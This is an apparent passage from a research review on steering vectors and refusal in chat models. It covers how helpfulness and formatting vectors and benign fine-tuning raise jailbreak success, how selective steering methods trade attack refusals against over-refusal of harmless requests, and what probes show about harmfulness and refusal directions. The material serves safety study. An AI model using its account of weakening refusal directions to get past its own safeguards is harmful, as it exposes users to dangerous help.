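Developers also use steering to make models more helpful or better at following instructions. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two steering vectors of this kind on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. The researchers computed a compliance vector from harmless instructions paired with compliant and refusing response openings, and a format vector from requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON format.

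Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the format vector raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points. But both also weakened safety on HarmBench. The compliance vector raised Llama-3-8B's rate of compliance with unmodified harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. The format vector raised Llama-2-7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%, even though the vector's training data had nothing to do with refusal. An automated attack on Llama-2-7B already succeeded on 77% of requests without steering, and the compliance vector raised that rate to 95% and the format vector to 89%.

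The format vector is better evidence of an accidental side effect than the compliance vector, because its strength came from a formula based on ordinary formatting examples. The team chose the compliance vector's strength partly by looking for a low refusal rate on *harmful* questions, which a developer interested only in helpfulness would have no reason to do.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) found damage that a basic safety test would miss, whereas compliance steering would have failed any such test. They used five steering methods to reduce over-refusal in four chat models, then tested the steered models on harmful requests in their original form and with added text meant to defeat refusal. The table gives the range across the five methods.

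| Model | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe responses to plain harmful requests | Safe responses under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% → 22–100% | 97% → 87–98% | 55% → 25–36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% → 50–90% | 88% → 85–93% | 60% → 42–55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% → 66–95% | 95% → 87–96% | 92% → 77–84% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35% → 50–55% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44–50% |

Scores on mathematics and general knowledge mostly changed little. A developer who checked only those scores and the responses to plain harmful requests would probably approve most of these vectors, even though all of them lowered safety under attack.

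Goyal and Daumé tried to prevent this by including harmful requests with refusals in the training examples. When they left those examples out, safety under attack fell about as much. One of the five methods is designed to make the steering direction independent of correct refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, it made the model answer every hard OR-Bench prompt, but it reduced safe responses under attack from 55% to 30%.

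### The geometry of the side effects

Adding a constant vector acts like moving the refusal threshold, whatever the developer's reason for adding it. A vector that points away from refusal weakens refusals, even if the developer derived it from formatting examples.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They compared the effect of vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness on attack success with each vector's cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction. In the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, this similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variation in the vectors' effects. Attacks succeeded more often with vectors pointing away from refusal and less often with vectors pointing towards it. The 3-billion-parameter model showed no relationship.

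Li and colleagues also removed the refusal component from each vector, which reduced the effects on safety but did not eliminate them. This result, unlike the correlation alone, shows that overlap with the refusal direction is a cause of the side effects, though apparently not the only one.

The threshold picture also suggests why the damage shows up in tests with attacks but not in tests with plain requests. Goyal and Daumé plotted Qwen2.5-7B's activations along the two directions in which they varied most. Harmful requests with attack text lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. As an invented example, suppose the log-odds of refusal are 6 for a plain harmful request and 0 for a disguised one. A vector that lowers both by 2 reduces the chance of refusal from 99.8% to 98.2% for the plain request, and from 50% to 12% for the disguised one. The first change is too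 small to notice in a test of 100 prompts.

Xiong and colleagues argue from a two-dimensional map of Llama-3-8B's activations. On this map, steering with the compliance vector moved 61% of harmful requests across a line into the harmless region, and steering with the format vector moved 58%. This is weak evidence, because the map distorts distances and the percentages do not match the model's behaviour. On a different set of harmful requests, the compliance vector reduced refusals from 86% to 30%, while the format vector reduced them only to 83%.

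The analysis of output tokens is more informative. Steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of an answer, where a chat model usually starts to refuse or help. Since each later token depends on the earlier ones, a small change at the beginning can determine the whole answer.

Steering can also change behaviours that have little to do with refusal. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures such side effects on sycophancy, reasoning, moral judgement and other behaviours. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the results depended on the combination of steering method, model and target behaviour, and poor combinations could cause severe side effects.

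### Mixing harmful requests into the steering data

As a simple remedy, Xiong and colleagues computed a new compliance vector from 50 harmless requests with compliant openings and 50 harmful requests with refusals, then tested it on Llama-3-8B.

| Llama-3-8B | Unsteered | Compliance vector | Mixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Harmful compliance, plain requests | 4% | 36% | 5% |
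| Attack success rate | 73% | 93% | 76% |

The unsteered and compliance figures for plain requests differ slightly from those in the main experiment. The mixed vector avoided nearly all of the damage, but this model had little to gain from steering: refusals fell from 2% to 1% on a test of 100 prompts, a difference of one prompt. The mixed vector may be safer only because it pushes less towards compliance, and applying the original vector more weakly might have worked equally well. Gemma-7B, which refused 18% of harmless requests, would have been a more demanding test. Goyal and Daumé used similar training examples, which brought no clear benefit in any of their four models, so there is little reason yet to expect mixed data to solve the problem.

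### Causation and larger models

All of these experiments ran the same model with and without the intervention, so steering almost certainly caused the changes in behaviour. The results are weaker evidence of how the models decide to refuse without steering. A large added vector can push activations far outside their usual range, and a direction that forces refusals there may play only a small part in ordinary refusals. Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it. But Wang, Miehling and colleagues found several distinct directions that work about equally well, so success with one does not identify a unique refusal mechanism. Joad and colleagues say they did not set out to establish causal mediation, which would mean showing that refusals normally depend on these directions.

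Most of this evidence comes from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Li and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion, and their results give no reason to expect the side effects to disappear in larger models. Among the Qwen models, the same overlap with the refusal direction had a larger effect on attack success at 14 and 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. But three models from one family are too few to establish a trend, and the leading commercial models are much larger and had different safety training.

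Many newer models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and this text can also affect whether they refuse. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested steering on such models using 100 harmful requests that they normally refused. Steering was less effective when the model had to keep its original chain of thought than when it could write a new one under steering. A compliant chain of thought written under steering also affected refusals after the steering had stopped. A vector's effect on a reasoning model's activations may therefore be a poor predictor of its effect on the final answer.

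## Experiments that steer only requests judged harmful

A constant steering vector pushes a model towards refusal equally strongly on harmless and harmful requests. Selective steering tries to avoid this by using each request's activations to set how strongly to steer. The best of these methods make models refuse most attacks while leaving their mathematics and ordinary answers almost unchanged. They do less well on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, because setting the strength still requires detecting which requests are harmful.

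### A detector followed by a vector

In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced conditional activation steering (CAST), which uses two directions. A condition vector c detects harmful requests, and a refusal vector r causes refusals. At one chosen layer, CAST computes a score that is, apart from a small nonlinear adjustment,

s(h) = |c · h| / (‖c‖ ‖h‖)

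The score is the absolute value of the cosine between the activation h and c. If the score falls on the harmful side of a threshold θ, CAST adds αr to the activations at later layers. Otherwise the model runs unchanged.

To find c, Lee, Padhi and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with an ordinary instruction from Alpaca. They set c to the direction along which the centred activations varied most. They then searched for the layer, the threshold and whether scores above or below it should count as harmful, choosing the combination that best separated the training prompts. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the resulting rule was to steer when the score at layer 7 fell below 0.048.

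With this rule, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83% of 450 new harmful prompts, up from 19%, and 2.4% of 500 new Alpaca instructions, up from 1.0%. In a Qwen 1.5 model, refusals rose from 46% to 91% on the harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% on the Alpaca instructions. A constant vector increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts alike. But the harmless test prompts came from the same dataset as the harmless training prompts, and few of them resemble anything dangerous.

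CAST's errors follow from those of its detector. Suppose the detector flags a share f of harmless requests, the model refuses a share q of the flagged ones after steering, and it refuses a share u of the others anyway. Its over-refusal rate is then

fq + (1 − f)u

The same formula gives the refusal rate for harmful requests if f is replaced with the share of them that the detector catches. If the vector always works (q = 1) and the unsteered model refuses nothing (u = 0), the steered model refuses exactly the requests that the detector flags. With the d′ = 2 detector from the earlier example, set to a 1% false positive rate, that would be 37% of harmful requests. An operator could get the same result without a steering vector by sending a stock refusal to every flagged request.

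Like probes, the detector can fail badly on unfamiliar subjects. When Sheng and colleagues applied CAST to three chat models, all three scored 0% on two mathematics tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the mathematics problems had condition scores on the harmful side of the threshold. The condition vector came from contrasting harmful prompts with everyday instructions, and mathematics problems resemble neither.

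According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the standard implementation of CAST checks its condition only while the model processes the prompt, so it cannot respond to harm that first appears in the answer.

### Other rules for when and how much to steer

Several methods replace CAST's on-off rule. SCANS (2024) steers towards refusal if it classifies the request as harmful and away from refusal otherwise. SafeSwitch trains a classifier on the model's internal states and turns on refusal steering when the classifier predicts an unsafe response. AdaSteer (2025) steers along two directions and sets the strength of each separately for every prompt. One direction controls how strongly the model refuses, and the other counteracts the first on requests that the model should answer. Each strength is a linear function of the activation's position, kept within fixed limits.

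Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared three of these methods with their own, *ALTSTEER*. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B first and Qwen2.5-7B second.

| Method | Safe XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 94%, 97% | 75%, 83% |
| CAST | 88%, 93% | 0.4%, 1% |
| AdaSteer | 94%, 90% | 72%, 7% |
| SafeSwitch | 79%, 74% | 74%, 82% |
| ALTSTEER | 94%, 95% | 74%, 83% |

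SafeSwitch barely affected performance in mathematics but made the models refuse many more prompts that sound alarming. AdaSteer worked well in Llama but severely reduced Qwen's performance in mathematics. A developer who ran only one of these tests, or tested only one model, could easily have approved a method that fails on other tests or models.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, by Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), makes the decision to steer gradual. At each token, a logistic regression estimates the probability that the text is of the unwanted kind, and the method scales the steering by that probability. In tests on toxic text, it lowered the toxicity score of Qwen2.5-7B from 29% to 10%, compared with 14% for the same vector applied constantly and 11% for CAST, at similar MMLU scores. These tests did not measure refusals. The method assumes that the two kinds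 of text are linearly separable. Where they are not, the estimated probabilities stay near one half, and every input gets about half the steering.

### AlphaSteer's null-space constraint

AlphaSteer tries to guarantee that harmless requests receive no push at all. Sheng and colleagues replace the fixed vector with one that a matrix Δ computes from the activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

They want Δh to be zero for harmless activations and equal to a refusal vector r for harmful ones. They derive Δ separately for each steered layer, in four steps.

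1. **State the constraint.** Put the activations of many harmless prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix H_b. Steering leaves all of them unchanged if ΔH_b = 0. Each row of Δ must then be at right angles to every harmless activation, which places it in the null space of H_b.

2. **Find the null space.** H_b has a column for every prompt, so it is more convenient to work with H_bH_bᵀ, which for Llama-3.1-8B is always 4,096 by 4,096. The two matrices have the same null space. If xᵀH_bH_bᵀ = 0, then multiplying by x gives ‖H_bᵀx‖² = 0, so x is at right angles to every column of H_b. The converse is immediate.

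3. **Build a projector.** Let the columns of U be the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ whose eigenvalues are zero. The matrix P = UUᵀ keeps the part of an activation that lies in the null space and removes the rest, so PH_b = 0. Writing Δ as MP then satisfies the constraint for any matrix M.

4. **Fit the refusal vector.** Put harmful activations in the columns of H_m, and let R contain one copy of r for each. Choose M to minimise

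   ‖MPH_m − R‖² + α‖MP‖²

   where the second term penalises large weights. The solution, with ⁺ marking a pseudoinverse, is

   M = RH_mᵀP (PH_mH_mᵀP + αP)⁺

The result is simpler than it looks. Since every column of R is the same vector r, the solution reduces to Δ = rwᵀ, where w is a single list of weights in the null space. The steering rule becomes

h′ = h + λ(w · h)r

AlphaSteer always steers along r, and a linear probe without an offset sets the strength. The probe is trained to output 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the 0 is imposed as a constraint.

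Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts and 2,000 harmful ones. They then applied seven kinds of attack to 100 AdvBench requests kept out of training. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order. The first column is a simple average over the seven attacks, because a few of the paper's averages do not match its individual results.

| Method | Attacks refused | Safe XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K accuracy |
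|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49%, 21%, 25% | 92%, 97%, 82% | 81%, 96%, 79% |
| Constant refusal vector | 100%, 100%, 99% | 4%, 72%, 6% | 65%, 1%, 0% |
| CAST | 83%, 67%, 73% | 90%, 94%, 76% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 93%, 97%, 98% | 91%, 96%, 79% | 84%, 95%, 79% |

With AlphaSteer, models also refused more attacks on average than with two methods that adjust the refusal vector and one that retrains the model. A judge comparing general answers from steered and unsteered models preferred the steered models' answers 48% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This is strong evidence that a selective rule can avoid the damage a constant vector does to performance on ordinary tasks.

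The mathematics results do not depend on mathematics problems in the training data. When Sheng and colleagues removed them, GSM8K accuracy changed by at most one point in Llama and Gemma and fell from 95% to 91% in Qwen.

Protection against attacks is more sensitive to the choice of λ. Against one attack that flips the characters of a request, the steered Llama model refused 2% of attempts at λ = 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5.

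### When harmful activations lie among the harmless ones

The constraint that protects harmless requests can protect harmful ones too. If a harmful activation is a linear combination of harmless ones, it equals H_b a for some list of coefficients a. The steering term is then

ΔH_b a = 0

and raising λ cannot help, because it multiplies zero.

This applies to the shopkeeper and the thief, whose identical questions have identical activations, but also to some requests that a probe could separate easily. In the earlier example with d′ = 8, a threshold on y separates the classes almost perfectly. But the harmless activations vary in both x and y, so combinations of them fill the whole plane and the null space contains only zero. An exact null-space rule therefore cannot steer any request in this example, even though the shared directions do little harm to a threshold detector.

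When a harmful activation lies only slightly outside the harmless span, steering it toward refusal can also shift new harmless prompts. Suppose the harmful activation has a component of 0.05 outside the span and a full refusal shift has size 1. Δ then has to multiply the outside component by 20. New harmless prompts will not lie exactly in the span of the training prompts. If one of them has a component of 0.01 in the same outside direction, the rule shifts it by 0.2, or 20% of the full refusal shift.

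Changing the strength does not solve this, because it scales both shifts by the same factor. The penalty α has the same limitation when there is only one outside direction. With 2,000 harmful prompts like this one and α = 10, the best multiplier falls from 20 to 6.7. The shift becomes 0.33 for the harmful prompt and 0.067 for the harmless one, so the ratio is still five to one.

The effect of a 20% shift depends on the request. If a full shift raises the log-odds of refusal by 10, a 20% shift raises them by 2. As in the earlier log-odds example, this would make the model refuse most borderline requests but very few ordinary ones. Leakage of this size could therefore barely change scores on a mathematics test and still cause many mistaken refusals of borderline requests.

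### Why the null space is approximate

With 14,000 harmless prompts and only 4,096 numbers in each activation, the harmless activations will normally span the whole space. The exact null space would then contain only zero, and AlphaSteer would never steer. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest eigenvalues as zero. They typically do this for 60% of the directions, which in Llama-3.1-8B makes about 2,458 directions available for steering and leaves 1,638 protected.

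Harmless activations have a small but nonzero amount of energy in the available directions. In Llama, the protected directions held 95.9% to 99.3% of the energy of harmless test activations, depending on the layer. Energy is squared length, so the part in the available directions was roughly 8% to 20% of an activation's length. Only that part's component along w affects the steering, so the leakage can still be small.

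Making more directions available lets AlphaSteer use more of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, at the price of more leakage. Sheng and colleagues measured this tradeoff in Llama:

| Directions treated as null | Attacks refused | Safe XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 93% | 81% |
| 30% | 92% | 92% | 80% |
| 60% | 93% | 91% | 84% |
| 90% | 98% | 88% | 78% |
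| 99% | 99% | 78% | 33% |

The results are similar between 30% and 60%, so a developer would not need to tune this setting precisely. The choice of harmless prompts matters more. With 3,000 instead of 14,000, the steered model answered only 58% of XSTest's safe prompts. A company whose customers ask about unusual subjects would therefore need harmless examples of those subjects, including ones that resemble harmful requests. But each such example moves the protected span closer to the harmful activations the company wants to steer.

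The tradeoff remained when a small neural network replaced the linear rule. The share of attacks refused stayed about the same, at 93%, but the share of safe XSTest prompts answered fell to 64%.

### Steering when the model already leans towards refusal

In ALTSTEER, Kwon and colleagues instead compute the cosine between the activation and the refusal vector at every layer and steer if the average is positive. This average measures whether the model already leans towards refusing, so it measures harmfulness only indirectly.

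The researchers compared ALTSTEER's signal with CAST's condition score and with Latent Guard, which compares an activation with typical harmful and harmless examples. CAST flagged many mathematics problems, while Latent Guard missed many harmful prompts. ALTSTEER's signal separated harmful prompts from mathematics problems more consistently. However, all the harmless prompts were mathematics problems, which are far in subject from the harmful prompts, so the comparison does not show how well the signals handle borderline requests.

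In a further test, ALTSTEER's gate flagged 77% of harmful prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and 81% in Qwen2.5-7B. Of the prompts it flagged, 96% in Llama and 99% in Qwen were harmful. These shares are high partly because about 39% of the test prompts were harmful. The figures imply that the gate also flagged about 2% of harmless prompts in Llama and 0.6% in Qwen. At those rates, if 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, only about 3.5% of the requests steered in Llama and 12% in Qwen would be harmful.

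A gate that detects whether the model already tends to refuse is also poorly suited to catching harmful requests that the model is about to answer. Consistent with this, ALTSTEER did not increase Llama's refusals on any of the four test sets of harmful requests.

Kwon and colleagues mainly aim to improve the refusals. They collected refusals with an explanation and a safe suggestion, along with bare refusals of the same requests. They used the difference between the two sets' average activations as a second steering vector, after removing its component along the refusal vector. Refusal steering starts strong and fades as the answer gets longer, while steering with the second vector grows stronger, so the answer should open with a refusal and go on to something useful.

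Steering raised the share of Llama's answers to harmful requests that offered an alternative from 25% to 75%. Among those answers, however, the share that also leaked harmful information rose from 9% to 18%. Answers with a safe alternative rose from 22% to 61% of all answers, and answers that offered an alternative but leaked harmful information rose from about 2% to 13%. Qwen already offered alternatives 90% of the time, and steering slightly reduced the share with safe ones.

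Offering useful alternatives to refusal could make detection errors less harmful. If a shopkeeper's question about shoplifting triggers the gate, advice on preventing theft is much better than a bare refusal. But Kwon and colleagues measured alternatives only on harmful requests, so their results do not show how much these would help a user whose safe request was misjudged.

### Independent tests on borderline requests

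The most direct independent test is *PatchBench*, in which Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) evaluated CAST, AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and a constant vector. For each model, they started with 50 harmful requests that it had answered. A language model then wrote 29 variations of each. Nineteen kept the harmful intent, five kept the request's form but made it harmless, and five used its dangerous words in a harmless question.

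The first two columns of results are averages over Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The last two are for Llama alone.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Similar harmless requests answered | Similar harmless requests answered, Llama | Change in MMLU, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 30% | 98% | 97% | – |
| Constant vector | 90% | 52% | 48% | −6.2 points |
| CAST | 73% | 80% | 71% | −0.1 points |
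| AdaSteer | 85% | 83% | 65% | −5.8 points |
| AlphaSteer | 80% | 90% | 74% | −2.5 points |

Selective steering was clearly better than a constant vector in these four models. AlphaSteer had the best average on harmless requests, and in Qwen it refused 93% of harmful requests while answering 94% of similar harmless ones. In Llama, however, it left about a quarter of the harmless requests unanswered. Most of the extra refusals in Llama were for requests that kept the form of the original request, so AlphaSteer seems to have responded partly to phrasing, as many probes do.

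General knowledge tests can reveal little about overlap, as the CAST result for Llama shows. MMLU accuracy hardly changed, but the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that the model answered fell by 26 points. With AlphaSteer, Gemma's MMLU accuracy fell by ten points, while its answer rate on the similar harmless requests fell by only four. Standard utility tests mainly measure whether steering stays off when a request is far from anything harmful. They are still worth running, since most users ask ordinary questions and a method that breaks the model's ability to do mathematics is unusable.

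These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Canesse and colleagues chose each method's settings using other prompts of the same kinds. They also refitted the methods on their own data, so the results are not a replication of the original versions. The classifier that identified refusals agreed with the majority of human reviewers 93% of the time. When a different language model wrote the variations, CAST's average on harmless requests fell from 80% to 74%, and the other methods' averages changed by at most two points.

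The ranking also changed in Llama-4-Scout, a larger model with 109 billion parameters. AlphaSteer refused 80% of harmful requests and answered 75% of similar harmless ones, while CAST refused 45% and answered 95%. A developer could not safely choose between these methods for one model using results from another.

Tests on OR-Bench show similar variation. *LLM-VA* (2026) tested several models steered with AlphaSteer. One refused only 8% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but complied with 45% of AdvBench's harmful requests. Another complied with none of the AdvBench requests but refused 76% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, some of which it may have refused without steering. This second model refused only 17% of XSTest's safe prompts, so XSTest alone would have made its over-refusal look much milder.

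## What fine-tuning on harmless data changes inside a model

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it help with harmful requests. The early evidence comes from models that are now several generations old. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass over Alpaca's everyday instructions and helpful answers, then sent them 330 harmful requests. The share of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst possible harm score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2. Deliberately training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 openly harmful examples instead raised the share to 91.8%.

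Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations for the harmless case but tested neither. The model might forget its safety training, as neural networks often lose old skills while learning new ones, or training it to be helpful might work against training it to be harmless. Refusal rates alone cannot settle which explanation is right, because a model whose activations no longer distinguish harmful requests may give the same answers as one whose activations still do. Researchers have to compare activations before and after fine-tuning to tell them apart.

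### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

The result of such a comparison depends heavily on which token's activation one reads. The two most important positions are the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template, where the model computes the first token of its answer.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's activations carry different information at the last token of the request and the last token of the template. The paper compared requests that the model had handled wrongly with harmful requests it had correctly refused and harmless requests it had correctly answered. At the request's last token, harmful requests that the model had answered lay closer to the harmful group, and harmless requests that it had refused lay closer to the harmless group. At the template's last token, the wrongly answered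 requests lay closer to the answered group, and the wrongly refused requests lay closer to the refused group.

According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a longer post on the same work, chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers removed the template tokens that follow the request. Refusals therefore seem to form partly at those tokens.

The post acknowledges another possible explanation for the grouping, which is that the template's last token might also track harmfulness, but inaccurately for the requests that the model mishandles. To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at each position and steered with it. Both directions made models refuse harmless requests. The researchers then asked the model whether a request could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

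When the model was asked whether a request to make a cake was harmful, steering along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, steering along the refusal direction produced "No", although the right answer was "Certainly". A direction that represented harm would not cause this error. The refusal direction seems to make refusing words more likely whatever the question is. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions, and *HARC* (2026) also reports that they are separable.

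Zhao and colleagues found that even harmful fine-tuning left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a probe trained before such fine-tuning still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones fairly well afterward, though its threshold often failed. They also found that base models without safety training separated the same prompts almost as well, so the information seems to come mostly from pretraining.

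### Which harmless data weaken refusals

The largest study of fine-tuning on harmless data is Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. It covers eight aligned chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including one mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. The team fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 1,600 examples from each of five datasets, and trained all the weights of two models on three of the datasets. They repeated every run with three random seeds, producing 138 fine-tuned models.

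Another language model judged the answers to 288 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least ten percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models. The table covers the LoRA versions of the seven ordinary models, with 21 runs per dataset.

| Training data | Runs that weakened refusal | Median change in harmful compliance |
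|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 21 | +22 points |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 18 | +22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 | +15 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 | 0 points |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 | −1 point |

Fine-tuning on instructions weakened refusal much more than fine-tuning on exam-style problems, but the type of data did not reliably predict the effect on any single model. The exam-style problems in GSM8K still weakened refusal in all three runs of OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. Results also varied between runs on the same data. Three versions of Qwen3-14B, trained on Code-Alpaca with different random seeds, complied with 10%, 13% and 36% of harmful requests. A developer therefore has to test each fine-tuned model, even if an earlier run on the same data was safe.

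One possible reason for the difference is that instruction datasets teach a model to start helping straight away with requests phrased much like harmful ones. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that teaching a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can also make it more likely to answer harmful ones.

Harmless training data can also do more damage when it resembles harmful content. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, used harmless recordings to fine-tune models that accept speech. In Kimi-Audio, attack success rose from 5% to 87% after training on the quarter of one dataset closest in meaning to harmful prompts, but stayed at 5% after training on a random quarter. In another model, training on recordings that sounded similar to harmful content did more damage than training on recordings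 similar in meaning. A filter that removes the riskiest examples for one model may therefore leave in the riskiest ones for another.

### What changed at each position

Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on each aligned model's activations at the two positions, then applied them unchanged to every fine-tuned version. This tests whether the information is still present in the same form, whereas training a new probe for each version would show only that it was still present somewhere.

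Fine-tuning did almost nothing to weaken the frozen probes' ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests at the request's last token. Their AUROC was at least 0.9987 in all 138 models, and their separation d′ was between 97% and 113% of its original value. This included a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

At the template's last token, by contrast, models with weakened refusal kept a median of 0.38 of the original separation, compared with 0.87 in models that still refused. For each of the eight original models, every version with weakened refusal kept less separation than every version that still refused, although the gap was sometimes tiny (0.45 against 0.46 in OLMo-2-13B).

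This loss of separation barely lowers AUROC, because the classes began so far apart. If the d′ between two normal distributions fell from 8 to 3, AUROC would fall only from almost 1 to 0.98. The lowest AUROC at the template's last token was 0.981. Detection at the original threshold got much worse, because the scores of harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side while those of harmless requests had stayed in place. In models with weakened refusal, this threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the template's last token, but at most 3% at the request's last token.

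Llama-3.1-8B refuses a harmful request for instructions on how to rob a bank. After training on Alpaca, it begins its answer with a plan for the robbery, but after training on GSM8K it still refuses. Cao and colleagues scaled the probe's scores so that the aligned model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. At the template's last token, the bank-robbery request scored 1.02 before training, 0.52 after Alpaca and 1.01 after GSM8K. At the request's last token, the probe still classed it as harmful after training on either dataset.

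The same pattern held across requests. In models with weakened refusal, the median position at the template's last token was 0.39 for harmful requests the models answered and 0.62 for those they refused. At the request's last token, the answered ones were still at 0.95. The position at the template tends to track whether a model refuses, but doesn't determine it. For example, a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30 after Alpaca training, but Llama still refused it.

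So a model can fail to refuse a harmful request even when the request's harmfulness can still be read from its activations. At the template's last token, harmful requests drift towards harmless ones, and a researcher who looked only there might wrongly conclude that the model was losing the distinction. Overlap at one position does not show that the information is gone, which also limits what we can conclude from the MSO comparisons of activations described earlier, since they mainly used the last token of the answer.

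Position also matters for monitoring, because a detector at the template's last token becomes less sensitive as the model's refusals weaken. It is most likely to miss the requests the model is most likely to answer, so it would be a poor backup for refusals unless the operator reset its threshold after fine-tuning.

### Checks on the probes

Any fine-tuning might change the activations at the template's last token, whether or not it affects refusals, because training teaches a model new answers and the model computes the first token of every answer at this position. To measure this general effect, Cao and colleagues trained another probe to recognise long requests, since length is unrelated to harm. They also varied the type of probe and the test requests. The table shows the median share of the original separation that remained, listing models whose refusal weakened first and models that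 kept it second.

| Test | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03, 1.01 | 0.38, 0.87 |
| Linear probe refitted to each fine-tuned model | 1.03, 1.02 | 0.67, 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02, 1.01 | 0.51, 0.90 |
| Frozen linear probe, XSTest prompts | 0.96, 0.99 | 0.80, 0.96 |
| Frozen linear probe, requests from new sources | 0.84, 0.94 | 0.46, 0.89 |
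| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.72 |

The length probe also lost separation at the template's last token, so part of the change there is unrelated to safety. But harmfulness separation followed refusal much more closely than length separation did. The refitted probe recovered some of the lost separation, which suggests that fine-tuning rearranged some of the information and lost some of it.

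In models with weakened refusal, the activations at the request's last token moved by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but most of this movement did not affect the probe's scores. Similarly, the rotations that Tsatsos measured did little damage to probes. The result closest to forgetting appeared in OLMo-2-13B after GSM8K training, where probes on the outputs of individual parts of a layer also lost some separation at the request.

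The contrast between the positions is much weaker on XSTest, the most relevant of these checks for requests that resemble each other. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, the versions with weakened refusal kept slightly more separation at the template's last token than the versions that still refused (0.94 against 0.91 and 1.01 against 0.96, respectively). The link between refusal and this readout is therefore well supported for blatant requests but not for closely matched ones.

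The size of the loss in separation is also hard to interpret without comparing other versions of the same model. Across all 138 models, those with larger increases in harmful compliance tended to keep less of the separation (rank correlation −0.87). But five versions of Gemma-3-12B kept only 0.42 to 0.50 of it while compliance rose by at most 8 points, and versions of Qwen3-32B kept 0.57 to 0.76 while compliance rose by 11 to 20 points. A developer could use the readout to rank fine-tunes of one model, but not to estimate how often a model complies with harmful requests.

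The activations changed before most of the change in behavior. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the median separation at the template's last token had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This order fits the idea that the change in activations weakened refusals, but Cao and colleagues did not intervene on the activations and make no causal claim. Some link between activations and refusal is unavoidable, because the last layer's activation at this token determines how the answer begins. A more informative result is that the versions with weakened refusal began to diverge from the others at 30% to 69% of the model's depth, well before the last layer.

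The request readout also survived all 15 fine-tunes in a model that reasons before it answers, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The model's refusals before and after fine-tuning are hard to compare, because training on instructions made it almost stop writing out its reasoning.

### Unfamiliar and borderline requests

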